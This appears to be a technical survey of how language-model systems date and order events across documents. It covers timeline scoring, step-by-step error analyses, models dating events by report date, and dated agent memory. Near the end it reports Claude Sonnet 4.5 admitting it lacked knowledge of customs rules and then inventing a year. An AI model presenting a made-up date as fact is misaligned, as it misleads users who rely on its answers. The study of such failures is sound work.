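The TimelineAgent system works through a query in six steps, with separate prompts to a language model for each:

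1. Keep the sentences that might bear on the query.
2. Find the words in them that name events.
3. Pick out the events that are relevant to the query.
4. Date each event from the verb tenses, temporal expressions, ordering words and report date.
5. Drop events that the text denies or presents as merely conditional, and events outside the period the query covers.
6. Group mentions of the same event, by comparing the kind of event, the participants and the dates from step 4.

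### One score for events, dates and order

The score that QUEST uses comes from *SemEval-2015 Task 4* (Minard, Speranza and colleagues, 2015), a competition between timeline programs. The scorer turns each timeline into relations between events and dates. Under the rules on SemEval's *Tools* page, every event is "simultaneous" with its date, and any two events are either simultaneous or one is "before" the other. The scorer drops relations that follow from others. Precision is then the share of the system's relations that the reference timeline contains or implies, and recall is the share of the reference's relations that the system's timeline contains or implies.

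Suppose the reference dates the regulator's warning to 17 February, the fire to 10 March and the release of the inspection report to 30 March. It then has five relations, three that link an event to its date and two that order the events ("warning before fire" and "fire before release"). Four imaginary systems would score as follows.

| The system's timeline | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
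| Dates the fire to 11 March | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| Dates the fire to 2 April, after the release | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| Leaves the fire out | 3/3 | 2/5 | 0.57 |
| Adds the factory's closure on 14 April | 5/7 | 5/5 | 0.83 |

A one-day error now lowers the score less than leaving out the fire does, whereas it lowers Date F1 more. An error that also changes the order lowers the score twice as much as one that doesn't.

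The reference timelines also contain mistakes. The sample timeline that Minard and colleagues print dates a Steve Jobs keynote speech to 5 June 2005, but the source article, dated Monday 6 June, says he gave it "on Monday". QUEST's sample timeline for a 2005 earthquake in Iran puts the earthquake and its aftershocks in the same position because they share a date, so a system that correctly placed the aftershocks second would lose points.

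### What the system scored

The main model in the experiment was DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024. These are its F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | Entity | Aspect | Seed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 17.5 | 28.2 | 12.5 |
| TDAG, a general-purpose agent system | 29.6 | 36.4 | 23.7 |
| TimelineAgent | 37.9 | 42.9 | 33.1 |

Direct prompting, which asks for the whole timeline in one request, barely improved on older software. A hand-built program from 2015 scored 14.3 on the entity queries. TDAG, which generates its own breakdown of a task, found more of the correct relations for entity queries than TimelineAgent did (recall of 44.3 against 38.6), but it also included far more incorrect ones (precision of 22.2 against 37.2). Scores fell sharply when the model received TimelineAgent's full instructions in a single stage, so the separation into steps matters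 as well as the instructions.

Current models would probably raise all of these scores, and they might also change which step causes the most trouble.

### Correcting one step at a time

To locate the errors, the researchers replaced the output of one part of the system with human annotations and ran the rest unchanged. They corrected event detection, relevance matching and filtering together, because the datasets don't label those steps separately.

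| What the researchers corrected | Entity | Aspect | Seed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9 | 42.9 | 33.1 |
| Event selection (detection, matching and filtering) | 67.6 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| Dating | 55.6 | 52.4 | 41.0 |
| Coreference | 42.1 | 56.1 | 39.4 |

Choosing the right events matters most for every kind of query, and especially for seed-event queries, where relevant events are rare. Dating comes second for entity and seed-event queries, which tend to cover longer periods. Coreference comes second for aspect queries, because articles about one disaster repeatedly mention the same few events. An average aspect timeline has 23 mentions of 14 events.

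The firmest conclusion is that errors remain even when every event is correctly selected. An entity timeline still loses about 32 points, and those losses must come from dating and coreference. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) similarly supplied models with the correct document to separate errors in finding it from errors in understanding it. Across nine models, this fixed the answers to 37.0% of the questions, but another 29.2% stayed wrong.

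The size of the selection gain is harder to interpret because it combines corrections to several steps, while each of the other rows reflects a correction to only one. In a separate test, the researchers replaced each step's detailed procedure with a simple prompt and found that relevance matching contributed the most. This suggests that the main difficulty is deciding whether an event answers the query, rather than noticing the event.

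Dating errors also cause some selection errors. The system dates events before it filters them, and for seed-event queries it uses those dates to filter. If it misdates an event to before the pledge, it may discard the event as too early. Correcting the selection restores the event, so the experiment attributes the gain to selection rather than dating.

Part of the gain comes from conventions that a model would be unlikely to guess. Minard and colleagues excluded events in which a company took part only as a member of a group. Under this rule, a sentence in which "the two companies", General Motors and Chrysler, had received $13.4 billion adds nothing to either company's timeline, though most histories of General Motors would include the money. When three annotators independently marked events for one trial entity, the iPhone 4, their agreement was only 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

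Choices about which evidence is relevant to a pledge are even more debatable. *TimelineAgent* treats a report that 25 schools in Devon were among the first to offer free daily breakfast clubs as irrelevant to Labour's pledge, because it is local. Yet it counts a statistic about stable direct taxes as evidence on Labour's promise not to raise taxes on working people. The statistic stops at the financial year ending in 2024, before Labour took office that July, so a model that tracked dates closely would have good reason to leave it out.

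### Why the gains do not add up

Correcting all three parts at once would reproduce the reference timeline and score 100, a gain of 62.1 points for entity queries. Correcting each part separately gains 29.7, 17.7 and 4.2 points, which add up to only 51.6. The separate gains also add up to less than the full gain for aspect queries (49.6 of 57.1 points) and seed-event queries (52.5 of 66.9).

The difference comes from events that need more than one correction. Suppose a model omits the regulator's warning from its timeline, and would have misdated it to 23 February if it had included it. Both errors must be corrected to produce the right entry, because correcting only the selection adds the warning under the wrong date, and correcting only the dating changes nothing while the warning is still missing.

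A rough calculation fits the results well. Let s, d and c be the shares of correct relations that survive selection, dating and coreference, and assume that errors at the three stages are independent. Then

uncorrected score = s × d × c

Correcting one stage removes its factor, so the three corrected scores are d × c, s × c and s × d. Their product is (s × d × c)², so the square root of that product should equal the uncorrected score. For the three kinds of query, this predicts uncorrected scores of 39.8, 45.3 and 34.0, and the measured scores were 37.9, 42.9 and 33.1.

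If errors multiply in this way, the gain from improving one stage depends on how accurate the others are. Perfect dating adds 17.7 points to the system's current entity timelines. By the same calculation, it would add more than 20 points to timelines that already had the right events.

### How a coreference mistake becomes a dating mistake

Dating an event can depend on coreference, as it did for the fire in reports A and B. But TimelineAgent also uses dates to decide which mentions to merge. In its worked example, Steve Jobs announces Lion, a version of the Mac operating system, on 23 October 2010 and a medical leave on 17 January 2011. The system keeps the two announcements separate because their subjects and dates both differ.

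This check can fail by listing one event twice or by merging two events into one. Apple actually unveiled Lion on 20 October, so if another article led the system to the correct date, the two mentions would be three days apart and the system might list them as separate announcements. Jobs also announced a medical leave in January 2009, so an article that mentions "his medical leave" without a year could mean either leave. If that mention led the system to merge the two leaves, they would share one date, and one of them would disappear from the timeline.

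According to *Synergetic Event Understanding* (Min, Guo and colleagues, 2024), matching events across documents is hard because articles can describe different events in nearly the same words, and the same event in very different words. ECB+, a standard collection for testing coreference, deliberately includes pairs of similar events, such as magnitude 6.1 earthquakes in Indonesia in 2009 and 2013. A system that gets a year wrong loses one of the best clues that these are two earthquakes.

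QUEST's score has no relation meaning "the same event", so it captures coreference mistakes mainly through their effect on time. Under the published rules, a system earns full credit for two mentions of the fire dated 10 March even if it never merges them. The 13.2 points that correct coreference adds to aspect queries must therefore come largely from correcting mentions in the wrong place on the timeline, where the system had either split one event across two dates or merged two events under one date.

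The true effect of coreference could be larger or smaller than measured, because the labels are incomplete. QUEST takes its coreference labels for aspect queries from ECB+, whose annotators typically marked only the first sentences of each document, according to *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (2026). QUEST also excludes topics where merging mentions across documents created many conflicts with the annotated times and causes. Those are the topics where coreference and dating are most likely to interfere with each other.

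Older systems had the same circularity. *GPLSIUA* (Navarro-Colorado and Saquete, 2015) describes the program that did best in the 2015 competition when the organizers supplied the event words. The program merged mentions partly because they had similar dates. It selected events with an F1 of 65.7, but it gave the right date for only 34% of the events it selected correctly, so it was often comparing wrong dates. Its overall score was 25.4, and the best program that worked from raw text scored 7.9.

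In *Cross-Document Temporal Relation Extraction with Temporal Anchoring Events*, Fang and Glass linked each event to a news article about it and required events linked to the same article to share a date. A wrong link could give two unrelated events the same date. Their linking model ranked the right article first only 33.8% of the time, and adding the links raised the accuracy of their best ordering model from 56.6% to 57.1%.

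### One document compared with several

Early tests of language models on many documents could not separate these steps. *Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced TCELongBench, in which a model must put three events from a series of news articles in order. GPT-4 got 29.6% right, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A simple program that found an article for each event and sorted the events by the articles' dates did considerably better than the language models compared with it. But the correct answers also came from article dates, so the test favoured a program that ignored when the events happened.

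Wen, Han and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *From Single- to Cross-Document* (July 2026). They gave models two events from Chinese news, taken from either one article or two, and asked whether the two were the same event or, in a separate set of questions, how they were related in time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Same event? One article | Same event? Two articles | Time relation, one article | Time relation, two articles |
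|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 97.4 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 67.9 |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 97.0 | 93.3 | 71.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.0 | 91.0 | 68.7 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3 | 85.7 | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 93.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 | 46.3 |

All five models scored lower on coreference across two articles than within one, by between one point for GPT-5.2-Pro and 19 points for the smaller Claude-4.5-Haiku. Guessing would score 50% on these questions. Time relations were often easier across articles, and Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because the second article supplies extra clues such as explicit dates. The comparison is rough because the one-article and two-article questions are about different events, and because Wen and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o had got wrong.

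High accuracy on single pairs of mentions can still leave many errors in a timeline. An average entity timeline in QUEST has 26 mentions, which make 325 pairs. At GPT-5.2-Pro's cross-article error rate of 3.6%, a system would get about twelve of these wrong. Most real pairs are easier than the test questions, so the actual number should be lower, but one wrong merge is enough to make a date wrong.

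The benchmark also supports the finding that selecting events is difficult. Given a sentence and a short list of candidate words, models had to pick the ones that named real events and reject plans, denied events and metaphors. Claude-4.5-Opus did best, with an F1 of 0.86. In another task, models had to order at least three events from several articles, once by when they began and once by when they ended. Gemini-3-Pro got 66% of the orders right by beginning but 38% by end, while GPT-5.2-Pro got 84% and 83%. QUEST doesn't test endings, because its score places every event at its start.

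Dating an event can depend heavily on matching it with events in other texts. The *Shiji*, a Chinese history that reaches to about 94 BCE, spreads its account of a single war over the biographies of different people. *AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that dates each sentence to a range of months, and measures how far those ranges overlap with experts' ranges. The overlap was 100% when all the evidence was in one biography, but 71.2% in the two test cases that required evidence from another biography. On those two cases, people working without the system reached 67.1%, and a model given a single direct prompt reached 11.1%.

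In those cases, the system had to establish that two biographies described the same event or period, then use the better-dated passage to narrow the date range for the other. Lu and colleagues used only six test cases in all, but they repeated the experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model did substantially better with the step-by-step system than with direct prompting. The system transfers a date between biographies only after a separate check that the passages match, and it leaves doubtful matches for a historian to review.

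## Why is an event dated by when it was reported?

A model that dates the valve failure to 2 April has copied the publication date of report C. This error is harder to spot than an invented date because anyone who checks the source will find 2 April at the top of the article. Dating by report also tends to move events later, since reports of past events come after the events. In the factory case, it would reverse the order of the valve failure, the warning and the fire, and it would appear that nobody warned the company until after the fire.

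A model may date an event by when it was reported because it has no other full date, counts from the wrong day, follows an instruction to use the report date, or uses the date given by a majority of late reports. Fixing one of these causes often does not fix the others.

### The only full date on the page

The only complete calendar date in Report C is the date of the report itself, 2 April. If the answer format requires a year, month and day for every event, the model can copy that date without working anything out, but no other.

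*Just What You Desire* describes the same difficulty in news timelines, where an important event may happen before the article is published and the article may never give its exact date. Its system uses a program to find time references and write the calendar date in front of each sentence that contains one. In an article from 14 August 2024, a sentence with "yesterday" gets the prefix "(2024-08-13)". This would help date the release of the inspection report, but not the inspection itself, because report C has no time reference to convert.

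Articles that look back at earlier events are a particular risk. *QO-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested question-answering systems on 22,984 financial news articles and lists "publication date mistaken for event date" as one of the errors. In its example, a retrospective article led to an error of 59 days in the date of a sale by the company Newell.

Training may encourage models to date events by when they were reported, though the evidence is indirect. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a version of Google's T5 model on news sentences that each began with the publication year, such as "year: 2014". They defined a sentence's timestamp as either when it was written or a time when it was true. Treating the two as interchangeable did no obvious harm, since the model scored 29.6 on changing facts, such as which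 club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in a given year, compared with 28.1 for a model trained without the years. Most news describes the recent past, so training on it may teach a model to associate the date at the top with the events below.

### Counting from the wrong day

A relative expression such as "three weeks before the fire" needs a reference day, and the report date is often the wrong one. Counting back from the day report B came out, instead of the day of the fire, gives 23 February, a date that appears in none of the documents.

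The reference day can also change partway through an article. Suppose report C continued: "Inspectors first saw corrosion in October 2024. In November the company ordered a new valve." The company placed the order in November 2024, but a program that counts back from 2 April 2026 will date the order to November 2025. Yasuda and Ishihara found such errors in their rule-based program, which doesn't track the period an article is discussing.

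Summaries can also cause this error by separating a relative date from the day it is counted from. If an agent's notes on report C include "released on Monday" and the agent rereads them three weeks later, "Monday" points to a different week. Instructions for memory systems, which store notes from an agent's past conversations, differ on how to handle this. *TiMem* (2026) prompts the model to keep expressions such as "last week" and not to calculate calendar dates. This prevents arithmetic errors, but a later reader must still work out which day to count from.

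*ENGRAM* (2025) does the opposite. Its prompt describes a message's timestamp as the time it was sent and includes the instruction "Do not blindly copy the input timestamp". The model must convert relative time expressions to dates when it stores them and keep words like "yesterday" out of the summary. In one of the prompt's examples, a message from 22 July 2024 mentions camping "last month", and the trip is dated "June 2024", with no invented day.

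Later edits can still replace a correct date with a wrong one. *MemTrace* (2026) traced errors in Mem0, another memory system, and found a note about artwork that somebody had made "last week". An update changed the date from August, which was correct, to October.

### A fallback written into the instructions

Some systems use the report date because their designers instructed them to. SUnSET prompts a model to produce a dictionary of events keyed by date (year, month and day). The prompt includes an instruction to "feel free to use the published date" if an event's date is uncertain.

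In report C, the inspection would probably go under 2 April. The valve failure might too, since the format can't express "January" and the prompt allows a fallback. Sim and colleagues also check that each date appears in the article and remove illogical ones, but a publication date supplied with the article would presumably pass. The greater problem is that the output doesn't mark fallback dates, so the steps that group and rank events treat "2026-04-02" the same way whether the article stated it or the model used it as a fallback.

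Medical software uses similar rules. *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes* used a Llama model to build timelines for 200 cancer patients. The model looked for an explicit date near each mention of an event such as a transplant. If it found no valid date, the program assigned the date of the visit. A patient who told a new doctor about an old transplant could therefore appear to have had it on the day of the visit.

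### Outvoted by late reports

NTS-CoT's rule of giving each group of summaries its most frequent date fails when the articles share a reason for being wrong.

Suppose five articles mention a valve failure. A trade journal dates it to 14 January. Four newspaper articles published on 2 April say only that a valve "had failed", and the model takes their publication date as the date of the failure. A majority vote among the five articles then gives 2 April, by four to one.

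The system's date graph adds to the majority, because Lyu and colleagues link each publication date to itself, to the date in the article's summary, and to any date in a sentence that contains the search terms. If every article adds its own links and both halves of the score have equal weight, the two dates score as follows.

| Date | Links from a publication date to itself | Other links | Summaries in the date's group | Score |
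|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 14 January | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

The whole group of five counts towards 2 April, including the summary that gave the correct date. The self-links contribute 2 of the 6.5 points and would do so even if the model had dated every article correctly. The other 4.5 points come from the model's four wrong dates.

Voting works well against independent mistakes. If each of five summaries had a separate 20% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time, and even then they might disagree on the date. Here the four mistakes have the same cause and give the same date, because newspapers tend to cover a disclosure on the same day. More coverage therefore makes the wrong date look more certain. Counting only articles that state when the valve failed would have given 14 January, the date in the one article that does so.

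### Breaking news and old news

Dating an event by when it was reported is reasonable when journalists report it within hours. The error equals the gap between the event and the report, which depends on the kind of document.

| Document | Event | Error from using the report date |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news, 10 March 2026 | The fire | None |
| Report on an inquiry, 2 April 2026 | The valve failure in January | Two to three months |
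| Anniversary article, 10 March 2027 | The fire | One year |
| Leaked email from May 2024, published in May 2026 | A manager's complaint about the valve | Two years |
| Court judgment, February 2029 | The regulator's warning | Three years |

The anniversary article is especially misleading because the day and month are right. A system that uses dates to decide whether two mentions describe the same event may list a second fire in 2027. Court records have a different problem. A judgment can contain complete dates for the filing, the hearings and the ruling, all later than the conduct in dispute.

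SUnSET has the best Date F1 on T17 and Crisis among the systems compared earlier, so the fallback evidently does little harm on ordinary news coverage. It would do more harm in an archive. Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records*, used GPT-5 to extract disasters from 10,000 documents in a United Nations library. The earliest documents date from the 1980s, but 76 of the extracted records describe events before 1900. Using the publication date for those events would put them at least eighty years too late.

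Their instructions exclude publication, workshop and report dates. In one example, a 2014 study describes Hurricane Sandy's arrival on the evening of "October 29" and then lists refineries that were shut down "as of November 6 2012". GPT-5 correctly recorded 29 October 2012, which required taking the year from the later sentence but not the day.

Even in an inquiry or a judgment, the report date is the latest possible date for a past event. The valve failure and the inspection had both happened by 2 April 2026, but dating them to that day would be false for the valve failure and unsupported for the inspection. The limit doesn't apply to plans and forecasts, which may concern events that haven't happened yet.

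### Memories filed by the day of the conversation

An agent that talks with the same person over months learns about events from what the person reports in each conversation. On 28 May, the person may mention a trip planned for 29 May, or a job they left ten years ago. If the memory system files both under 28 May, it will have trouble finding them when the person asks about either by date.

In an example from *Cognis* (2026), the system was asked what James ate for breakfast "last Tuesday". It retrieved a note that he enjoys oatmeal instead of one saying that he had eggs and toast on Tuesday morning. The system ranked notes by when it had stored them, and it had stored the oatmeal note closer to the date in the question. Mismatches in date proximity caused 28% of the failures the researchers analysed.

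*Recall What Is Missing* (2026) prompts the model to treat the date in a question about what somebody "mentioned" as the date of the conversation, and to look for events shortly before it. This is sensible for an event like breakfast, but it would miss the valve failure, which was not reported soon after it happened.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dialogue Time*, propose a system called Temporal Semantic Memory, or TSM, that organizes memories by when things happened. It builds the memory in two stages:

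1. A language model extracts facts from each message and gives each one the time at which it held. Every fact keeps a link to the message it came from.
2. The system divides the facts by month and groups related people, places and things within each month. The model then writes summaries of the topics and of the user's habits and preferences, so that a week of messages about Tokyo can become one trip.

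When the user asks a question, a program works out which period it concerns. TSM retrieves messages and summaries with similar wording, drops summaries from other periods, and moves messages linked to facts from the right period to the top. In one example, a user asks on Tuesday 30 May 2023 about a cocktail from "last weekend". The program searches the whole week of 22 to 28 May rather than just the weekend, but TSM still finds the recipe.

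Su and colleagues tested TSM on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions that each come with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, TSM answered 74.8% correctly, compared with 62.6% for A-MEM, the best competing system. On the 133 questions about time, TSM scored 69.9% and A-MEM 47.4%. When stronger models wrote the final answers, TSM's overall score rose to 79.6% with Gemini 3 Flash but was only 74.6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

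The advantage was less consistent on LoCoMo, a benchmark with shorter conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, TSM scored 76.7%, compared with 71.8% when the model was given the full conversation. With Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, providing the full conversation scored higher, at 74.9% to TSM's 71.2%. Su and colleagues attribute this to the conversations being short enough for a model to read whole.

They also removed parts of the system and repeated the LongMemEval test with GPT-4o-mini.

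| Version | All questions | Questions about time |
|---|---|---|
| Full TSM | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| No ranking or filtering by time | 72.8% | 63.9% |
| No monthly summaries | 73.4% | 65.4% |

The six-point drop from removing ranking and filtering by time is a difference of eight of the 133 questions in a single run. That version still scored 16.5 points higher than A-MEM, so most of TSM's advantage on questions about time must come from something else. Neither removal tests the central claim directly, because neither version files the same memories by conversation date. A fairer comparison would change only the date attached to each fact and keep the messages, summaries and ranking rules the same.

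### Keeping both dates

The obvious remedy is to store the event time and the report date separately, as database designers have long done. The SQL:2011 standard supports both valid time, when a fact was true, and system time, when the database recorded it, and *TOKI* (2026) builds on this distinction. In the paper's example, a medical record lists Alice's medication as penicillin from March, and another entry on 15 April lists amoxicillin. The date of that entry doesn't establish that she changed drugs that day.

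Keeping both dates also lets a system work out what had happened by a given day and what the public knew by then, and a court may need both answers. By 12 March the valve had failed, the regulator had warned the company and the factory had burned, but on the evidence of these documents, the public knew only about the fire. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) applies the distinction to questions as well, with one field for when something happened and another for when the user talked about it. "What did I do on 3 June?" and "What did I tell you on 3 June?" therefore lead to different searches.

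The report date is itself useful evidence. *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking* (Allein, Saelens and colleagues, 2023) tested fact-checking programs that were given the publication dates of claims and evidence, the dates mentioned in their text, or both. The dates improved the programs' verdicts, and using both kinds improved them more.

Separate fields for the two times are little use if a system fills both with the same date. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) has separate valid and transaction times, but the valid time is typically the timestamp of the conversation. *LEDGER* (2026) defines both times but works in a restricted setting where they are equal. A system like this can show when it recorded the valve failure, but it has no separate record of when the valve failed.

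Updates can also mix up the dates. *ElephantBroker* (2026) records when an event occurred, when the system stored it and when anything last changed. But when a new fact replaces an old one, it marks the old one as ending when the system stored the new one. Suppose the company replaced the valve on 20 February and the agent learned of it on 2 April. The memory would wrongly show the faulty valve in place during the fire. The old fact should end on 20 February, with 2 April kept as the date the agent found out. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) has separate fields for these two dates, and it keeps the old fact so that people can check what the new one replaced.

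A good record would also include the basis for the event time. For the factory case, three entries might look like this:

| Event | Event time | Basis | Report date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve failure | January 2026 | "in January", with the year from the report date | 2 April 2026 |
| Regulator's warning | About 17 February 2026 | "three weeks before the fire", with the fire dated from report A | 16 March 2026 |
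| Inspection | Unknown, before 30 March 2026 | No date given, but earlier than the release of its report | 2 April 2026 |

The second entry shows that the warning's date would also change if report A turned out to have the wrong day for the fire. The third entry leaves the event time open, which a format with a single required date does not allow.

### How often do models make this substitution?

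No published study appears to have separately measured how often language models date an event by when it was reported. The nearest figure comes from *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026), which analysed the mistakes of a conversational memory system. In 44% of its errors on questions about time, the system gave the date of the conversation instead of the date the speaker meant. For example, Melanie said she had painted a sunrise "last year", but the system dated the painting to 8 May 2023, the day of the conversation.

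That 44% is a share of errors, so how often the system substitutes one date for the other overall depends on its error rate. If it got 30% of time questions wrong, the substitution would affect about 13% of its answers. If it got 5% wrong, the substitution would affect about 2%.

Other studies count wrong dates without separating out those with this cause. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024) put the visit date at the top of each clinical note, which could easily lead a model to give that date instead of the exam date. In the notes that two experts reviewed, GPT-4 gave 19 wrong dates, and Llama 2 got only the date wrong in 23 cases.

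Andreozzi and colleagues list "potential publication-date substitution" among their system's failures, and explain that it is hard to detect when a report came out in the same year as the event. They also score only the year. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 of 91.4, and Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0, but dating the valve failure to April 2026 instead of January would not have lowered either score.

A direct test would change the report date and leave the rest of the document alone. It could use invented events, so that a model couldn't remember the answers from training, and proceed as follows:

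1. Write articles about events that happened weeks or years before publication.
2. Make copies with different publication dates, moved by whole weeks so that the weekdays still fit. Report C could appear on 2, 9 and 30 April, with one further copy that has no date.
3. Ask for the date of every event, and accept a month, a range or "unknown" as an answer.
4. Compare the answers across the copies.

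The release of the inspection report should move with the publication date, because "Monday" depends on it. The valve failure should stay in January 2026 in all three dated copies, and the inspection should never get an exact day. If the model's date for the valve failure is 2 April in one copy and 30 April in another, it is taking the date from the top of the page. The rate would be

substitution rate = answers that give the report date / events that happened on another day

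Variations on the test could separate the causes. Researchers could give the model the same articles with and without permission to use the publication date. They could replace "in January" with a date given relative to another event, and check whether the model counts from the wrong day. To measure the effect of voting, they could start with the trade journal's date of 14 January and add undated newspaper reports one at a time until the model changes its answer.

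## What do models do when no source gives the date?

The only evidence about the valve replacement in the factory case is an undated memo, which places it after an inspection that also has no date. Suppose somebody gives a model the four documents on 1 May 2026 and asks when the company replaced the valve. The model can work out an interval from the evidence, recall a date from its training data, or invent one.

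| Origin of the answer | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Between January and 1 May 2026 | The replacement followed the inspection, which followed the valve failure in January. The memo describes it in the past tense and existed by 1 May. |
| Memory | 20 February 2026 | A press release in the training data, if the factory were real |
| Invention | 6 April 2026 | None, though a week after the release of the inspection report sounds plausible |

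The inferred interval holds only if the memo and report C concern the same valve and inspection, and it doesn't show whether the factory had a new valve when it burned. The exact dates imply opposite answers to that question.

A remembered date may well be right, and an investigator can use it to decide where to look. But the documents don't support it, so the reader needs to know where it came from. The model may be unable to identify the source, because it produces remembered and invented dates in the same way, by generating likely text.

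Sometimes a model invents only part of a date. Report C places the valve failure in January. If the answer format requires a day, the model may write "15 January 2026". The year and month are right, but the day has a 1 in 31 chance of being right. The invented day is easy to miss because the rest of the date agrees with the source.

Like TimeML, the QUEST test set uses X for the unknown parts of a date to avoid false precision. The valve failure becomes 2026-01-XX and the replacement XXXX-XX-XX. The notation works well for a missing day or month, but it can't express most intervals. The inspection took place between January and 30 March, and the closest QUEST date is 2026-XX-XX, which would also include December.

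### How reliable are remembered dates?

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, all from 2024 or earlier, to date major events from memory. The events came from Wikipedia's pages on individual years between 1750 and 2023, and the study left out any description that contained a year.

| Model | Right to the year | Right to the day | Relative fall |
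|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 56.3% | 27% |
| Command R+ | 75.5% | 38.7% | 49% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4% | 36.0% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5% | 32.9% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.9% | 24.6% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 13.0% | 75% |

The last column shows the share of its accuracy that each model lost, so GPT-4's 27% is a drop of about 21 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues print 43% for Gemma 2, but their own scores give 53%. They also report accuracy to the month, but two models scored lower on months than on full dates. That would be impossible on the same set of answers, because a correct full date includes the correct month.

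A full date from Llama 3.1 was therefore right about one time in eight, although its year was right more than half the time. The model's wrong years tended to be too recent, and the worst was off by more than 300 years. The events all fall between 1750 and 2023, so that answer must have been before 1723 or after 2050.

Newer models surely know more dates, but these events were important enough for Wikipedia's year pages. A valve replacement at one factory might appear in only one training document or none.

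A model may also answer a question about an event correctly but fail to give the event's date. Wallat and colleagues asked models questions such as who was the American president in 2005, then reversed them to ask when Bush was president. GPT-4 answered 31.4% of the original questions correctly, but only 16.5% in both versions. The other five models failed the reversed version of more than half the questions they had answered correctly in the original form.

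In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues tested whether models associate facts with the right period. Their dataset, TimeStress, has 2,003 well-known facts that held for a limited time, such as Barack Obama's presidency. For each fact, they compared the probability a model gave the answer when the question began with a correct date and with an incorrect one, such as "In 2011" and "In 1998" for Obama. The model succeeds if the answer is more probable with the correct date. A typical fact has 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, which are a mix of years, months and exact days.

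The five most consistent of the 18 open models won between 72% and 83% of these comparisons. But the best of them, Gemma 2 27B, won every comparison for only 6% of the facts. A perfect record is hard to achieve because a typical fact involves roughly 270 comparisons between dates of the same precision. If these were independent, a model that won 99% of them would have a perfect record on only about 7% of facts, so the share of comparisons won is the better measure of the models' knowledge.

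The size of the errors is more worrying than the 6%. Among facts for which a model got at least 95% of the comparisons right, 28% of the wrong dates it preferred were far from the right period. For Obama's eight-year presidency, "far" would mean before 2005 or after 2021. About 5% were even further off, equivalent to before 1981 or after 2045. A person who knew a fact that well would be unlikely to make such a mistake.

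When a model had a perfect record on a fact at one level of precision, such as years, it failed to keep that record at another level 38% of the time. For example, a model could reliably associate Obama with 2011 and still assign a higher probability to a wrong month than to a right one. TimeStress measures probabilities rather than the dates a model writes, so these rates don't translate directly into errors in a chronology. But they suggest that a correct year is weak evidence that the month and day given with it are correct.

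### When the documents and the model's memory disagree

A model given relevant documents may still answer from memory. TIDE, the benchmark in *Time Present and Time Past*, is useful for studying this because its documents keep changing. It has 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. An old rule remains the correct answer for the period when it applied, so a model can remember a real rule and still give the wrong one for the date in the question.

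For example, one question was about the legal basis for making customs rules as of 29 May 2024. The correct answer is the Customs Act of 2023. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from April 2026, named the Customs Act of 1969 from memory, and it gave the same answer when the researchers supplied the relevant document.

A model given a document can also replace a correct answer from memory with a wrong one. Gemini 3.5 Flash recalled that a set of rules came into force on 5 June 2016, which matches the benchmark's reference answer. Given the document, it changed its answer to 2 June, which it equated with 19 Jaishtha 1423 in the Bangla calendar. The researchers say that it misread the Bangla date. 19 Jaishtha 1423 does correspond to 2 June 2016, so either Gemini misread the digits or the reference answer is wrong.

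Across nine models released between August 2025 and May 2026, supplying the document turned a correct remembered answer into a wrong one on 5.5% of the questions. When models had the documents, they overrode them from memory or gave a date that conflicted with them in only 4–5% of their wrong answers.

The stronger claim in the paper's abstract is that models tend to follow a confident answer from memory over the supplied text. This seems to rest on a test in which the prompt contained a false statement, such as a claim that an order from 2015 made a change that really came in 2016. Models adopted the false statement 65% of the time without the official document and 16% of the time with it. Both the false statement and the correction were in the prompt, so the test shows how models choose between two texts, not whether they favor memory over text.

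Documents improved the models' accounts of what happened more than the dates they gave. Among answers that needed a date, the share with the right substance but the wrong date rose from 2% without documents to 10% with them. Some of these must be answers that would have got both the substance and the date wrong without documents.

### Prompts and scores that encourage guessing

In another TIDE test, a statement gave customs officers ten working days to release certain guarantees under rules dated 18 May 2025. The real limit is seven days. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working without documents, wrote in its reasoning that it had no knowledge of these rules. It then answered that the error was in the date and gave 18 May 2022 instead, keeping the day and month from the statement and inventing the year.

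The prompt encouraged this by describing the statement as incorrect and requesting the correct fact, without offering "I don't know" as an option. TIDE's multiple-choice prompt is more explicit, with the instruction "if you are unsure, choose the most likely one".

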